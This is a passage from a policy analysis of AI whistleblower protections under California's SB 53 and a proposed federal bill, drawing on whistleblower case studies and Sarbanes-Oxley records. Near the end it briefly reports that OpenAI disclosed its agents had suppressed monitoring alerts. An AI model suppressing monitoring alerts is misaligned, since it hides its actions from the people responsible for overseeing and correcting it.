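Low opposition can make a clause easier to bargain away. Legislators defend the provisions their allies would be furious to lose, and an uncontroversial clause may have no allies who care that much.

A letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026) in September offers some evidence for this. The 20 organisations that signed it include Encode and the Secure AI Project, which sponsored SB 53, as well as Public Knowledge and the political arm of Demand Progress, which had both been named as supporters of the federal whistleblower bill. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had been ready to give up his OpenAI equity for the right to speak, signed as an individual. The letter cites "multiple whistleblower accounts" as a reason for Congress to act. Its minimum demands are binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and no replacement of strong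 state laws with weaker federal ones. It mentions whistleblower protections after these, among the "other important measures" that deserve attention.

The ranking is sensible if you think a company should not be free to release a dangerous model in the first place. But if even Kokotajlo will sign such a list, a senator looking for something to give up could reasonably guess that these groups might accept a bill without whistleblower protection.

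One reply is that the demand to keep strong state laws would protect SB 53's whistleblower sections along with the rest of the act if Congress accepted it, so the signatories may have thought they were already defending those sections. Another is that negotiators make concessions to get something in return, and nobody has offered much for deleting this clause. Trade groups care far more about audits and liability, and Grassley would also notice if the clause disappeared.

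Whistleblower protections seem more likely to be gradually narrowed than deleted, as happened with the clause in California's SB 53. The same may be happening in the Great American AI Act. It has a whistleblower section, which its sponsors can point to, but no anonymous channel or notice of rights, and perhaps no protection for warnings about dangers that break no law. Few organisations will oppose a bill over omissions like these, particularly when the bill also includes preemption, which needs their attention more.

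## How much risk would these protections bring to light?

A whistleblower law exposes a danger only if an employee reports something she would have kept to herself without the law, and someone with the power to act takes the report seriously. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and Congress has not passed the federal bill, so most of the evidence on both points comes from other industries.

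### What moved 30 earlier whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases from 1978 to 2020, drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers kept by the Government Accountability Project and Wikipedia. The researchers typically spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, reading interviews, news reports and academic work. They filled in 58 fields about the whistleblower, the organisation, the wrongdoing, the reports and the motives. They marked a point as unclear when the sources did not settle it, so many of their results are ranges.

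Between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and 20 to 30 per cent lost their jobs unjustly. At least 87 per cent acted partly for moral reasons. Half made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83 per cent made their last one to an outsider.

At least 13 of the 30 feared retaliation, and at least 12 doubted that anyone would act on what they said. A ban on retaliation helps those who fear it but does little for a researcher who expects an agency to ignore her.

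Money was a motive in eight cases, but only four people used a legal process that could have paid them. Beri and Baker still recommend rewards, relying mainly on experiments by other researchers and on the SEC's programme, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty. They suggest a higher share for AI workers unless the penalties are very large. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people. Critics worry that rewards attract false reports. The researchers reply that false tips do little harm as long as the agency rarely penalises anyone because of them.

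Such rewards would be of limited use for the dangers AI safety groups care about most. If a company has broken no law, there is no penalty to share. Even the maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53 is $1 million, so the whistleblower would receive between $100,000 and $300,000 under the SEC's percentages, which may be less than a year's pay.

Only four of the 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it. The researchers still recommend anonymous reporting. They attribute the low number partly to stress and partly to their choice of famous cases, since anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to become famous. They also want a government office for AI whistleblowers to advise people who are unsure whether they have reasonable cause to report. Such an office would be useful under SB 53, because the law's threshold for a catastrophe is so hard to judge.

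The study's more basic limit, which Beri and Baker acknowledge, is that everyone in the sample spoke up successfully. Without comparable people who stayed silent, nobody can tell which conditions mattered. The researchers took notes on colleagues who had kept quiet, but found the information too sparse to publish. The cases also differ from AI in that at least 90 per cent of these whistleblowers knew the general scope of the wrongdoing, which in most cases was still going on. A researcher who fears what a model might do after release has much less evidence.

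### The record of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal. Its whistleblower section has the same burden of proof as SB 53 and the federal AI bill. One legal scholar called it "the most important whistleblower protection law in the world".

The count of more than 1,000 dismissals among the first 1,600 or so complaints comes from an October 2010 letter to the Labor Secretary from Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley, who wrote that section. River Cities' Reader (2010) printed the letter with a press release. The release suggests that all of these workers lost because they worked for a private subsidiary of a public company, but the letter says only that "many" did.

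The letter's wording is safer. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) analysed all of the more than 700 decisions from the act's first three years. The department's investigators ruled for the worker in 13 of 361 cases, or 3.6 per cent. When they ruled for the employer, one reason they gave in 15.4 per cent of cases was that the employer was not covered. Judges who heard appeals gave that reason in 28.9 per cent.

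Other obstacles were at least as common. At the time, workers had 90 days to complain, and investigators cited a missed deadline in 18.8 per cent of their rulings for employers. The federal AI bill borrows its procedures from an aviation law with the same deadline. The most common reason investigators gave for ruling for employers, at 35.5 per cent, was that the worker's report had not contributed to her punishment. Moberly believes that investigators often misapplied the burden of proof, partly for lack of money. Workers won 10.7 per cent of the cases in which investigators considered causation, and 55.6 per cent of those in which judges did. The second figure comes from a handful of cases, because judges ruled for only six workers in total.

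Employers' lawyers offered a simpler explanation, that most of the claims were weak. They told the Center for Public Integrity (2010) about a woman who used this law on corporate fraud to complain about her office's ventilation. But investigators also rejected the claim of Amy Stroupe, who had uncovered a Ponzi scheme while working for the bank BB&T. A judge later found it "virtually unfathomable" that the bank would have fired her for the minor reasons it gave. The bank denied wrongdoing and settled.

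Congress extended the act to subsidiaries in 2010, but the Labor Department still upholds very few complaints. The table's first column comes from the Center for Public Integrity, and the other columns are totals of annual figures from OSHA, the department's investigating agency.

| Outcome | Sarbanes-Oxley, 2002 to June 2010 | Sarbanes-Oxley, 2018 to 2023 | Aviation law, 2018 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
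| Upheld | 25 | 9 | 13 |
| Settled | 230 | 156 | 81 |
| Dismissed | 1,066 | 466 | 330 |
| Withdrawn or taken to federal court | No figure | 172 | 60 |

About a fifth of the recent complaints under each law ended in a ruling for the worker or a settlement. Some settlements are generous, while others include little more than a letter of recommendation.

These figures count retaliation claims, so they are a poor measure of how much fraud came to light. A worker can expose a fraud and still lose her case, and the table leaves out companies that decided not to punish anyone. A 2010 remark by David Michaels, then the assistant labor secretary responsible for OSHA, is more informative. He observed that few people on Wall Street or in the mortgage industry had come forward before the financial crisis, though the act had been in force for years. Part of the reason may be that much of the reckless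 lending was legal, so an employee who warned about it would have had no clear protection.

An AI whistleblower would also have to wait behind other complainants. *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, by Conn Maciel Carey, a law firm that advises employers, reports that OSHA's whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, while complaints rose. The Department of Labor has proposed moving 38 of the 114 to a new office that would handle every retaliation law except the one on workplace safety. The AI bill would probably go to that office, along with about two dozen other laws.

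### What retaliation costs each side

California's $10,000 penalty for retaliation equals about ten minutes of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue. LawAI doubts that the penalty would deter anyone, though a worker's own lawsuit might.

The federal bill would cost a company more. A researcher who earns $300,000 a year and is out of work for 18 months would lose $450,000 in salary, and double back pay would bring her $900,000. The extra money partly makes up for the risk of losing. If she had an even chance of winning, her expected award would be $450,000, equal to her lost salary. If her chance were one in five, roughly the rate at which Sarbanes-Oxley complaints end in a win or a settlement, it would be $180,000.

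Her real position could be better than this. A good lawyer can tell a strong case from an average one. She might also get her job back or find another quickly, although new earnings would normally reduce the back pay.

Equity could make it much worse. The nearly $2 million that Daniel Kokotajlo risked in 2024 is more than twice the $900,000 award. His equity had already vested, and an employer that cancelled vested shares because of a protected report would risk a second claim. Unvested shares are the harder problem. If the researcher also lost $1 million in unvested shares when the company fired her, her losses would total $1.45 million, and she would be $550,000 short even after winning. The bill allows compensatory damages that might fill the gap, but Gitau and colleagues describe the case law on unvested equity as unsettled.

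For the company, $900,000 is only 0.18 per cent of $500 million. Bad press may worry it more. OpenAI dropped its exit terms in 2024 because of press coverage, according to Sayidali and colleagues. A worker still cannot safely go to the press, but a retaliation lawsuit is public unless the company can force it into private arbitration. The federal bill's ban on forced arbitration may therefore deter companies more than its double back pay does.

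### What California can do with a report

Suppose a covered employee at a large frontier developer finds that a new model gives expert help with a pathogen. The company has followed its published framework and broken no law. If she uses the internal channel, her report must reach the directors within about three months. They are the only people in this example who clearly have the power to delay the release.

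She may also write to the Attorney General or call the office's whistleblower hotline, whose staff must refer calls to the appropriate government authority, though in this case it is hard to say which authority that is. LawAI finds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law. The Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and no federal agency has established jurisdiction over such risks. Her report might lead only to a sentence in the Attorney General's annual summary.

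A whistleblower would also risk being identified. SB 53 exempts her report from public-records requests, but LawAI notes that the law does not require officials to protect her anonymity or keep what she tells them confidential. An official who called the company to check her story could reveal her identity.

One defence of this arrangement is that SB 53 was meant mainly to inform later policy, not to stop releases. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, describes its aim as producing evidence about AI risks for policymakers to use. An employee's report that leads to no action this year might still persuade legislators to act next year. That is a benefit, but it does little for an employee who thinks a model will be dangerous on the day of its release. It also requires officials who can tell a serious technical warning from a mistaken one, and LawAI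 urges both state offices to acquire that expertise.

A whistleblower's report is more likely to lead to action if the company has broken a rule. The Attorney General can then seek penalties under SB 53, and he has wider powers under other laws, which he used in 2026.

### The first year

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed the company at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November he sued OpenAI, accusing it of deceiving the public about safety and calling its practices a public nuisance under state law, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He wants a court to order changes and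 make the company give up any profits from those practices. OpenAI replied that Bonta is singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on what happened.

The lawsuit makes the lack of a clear mandate look less serious, because Attorney General Bonta's legal theory does not depend on SB 53. If the court accepts it, some dangers that seem to break no law today might count as public nuisances, and employees of any rank could argue that section 1102.5 protects them for reporting those dangers. But Bonta acted after a break-in that OpenAI itself had announced, and he also cited the company's later disclosure that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts. A whistleblower may have helped him in confidence, though there is no public sign of that.

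There are no official figures yet, because the Attorney General's first summary is not due until 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. No retaliation lawsuit under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026. Companies may be behaving well, or employees may be staying silent. Disputes may also be going to private arbitration, which SB 53 allows.

The best-known dispute of the year began in early January, within days of the law taking effect, when OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president of product policy, after a leave of absence. She had opposed the company's plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT. The Currency reports that OpenAI told her the dismissal was related to sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". The company said she had made valuable contributions and denied that her objections were related to her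 departure.

SB 53's protection for warnings about catastrophic risk would probably not have helped her, because erotica is unlike any danger the law lists. Section 1102.5 would apply if she had told her superiors that the product would break a law, such as one protecting children. The federal bill might cover a complaint that the company was ignoring a serious danger to young users. Under any of these laws, the timing would help her show that her objections contributed to the dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her over the discrimination complaint alone. If it did, it should win even if some managers had resented her objections, and the court would not have to decide whether she was right about the product.
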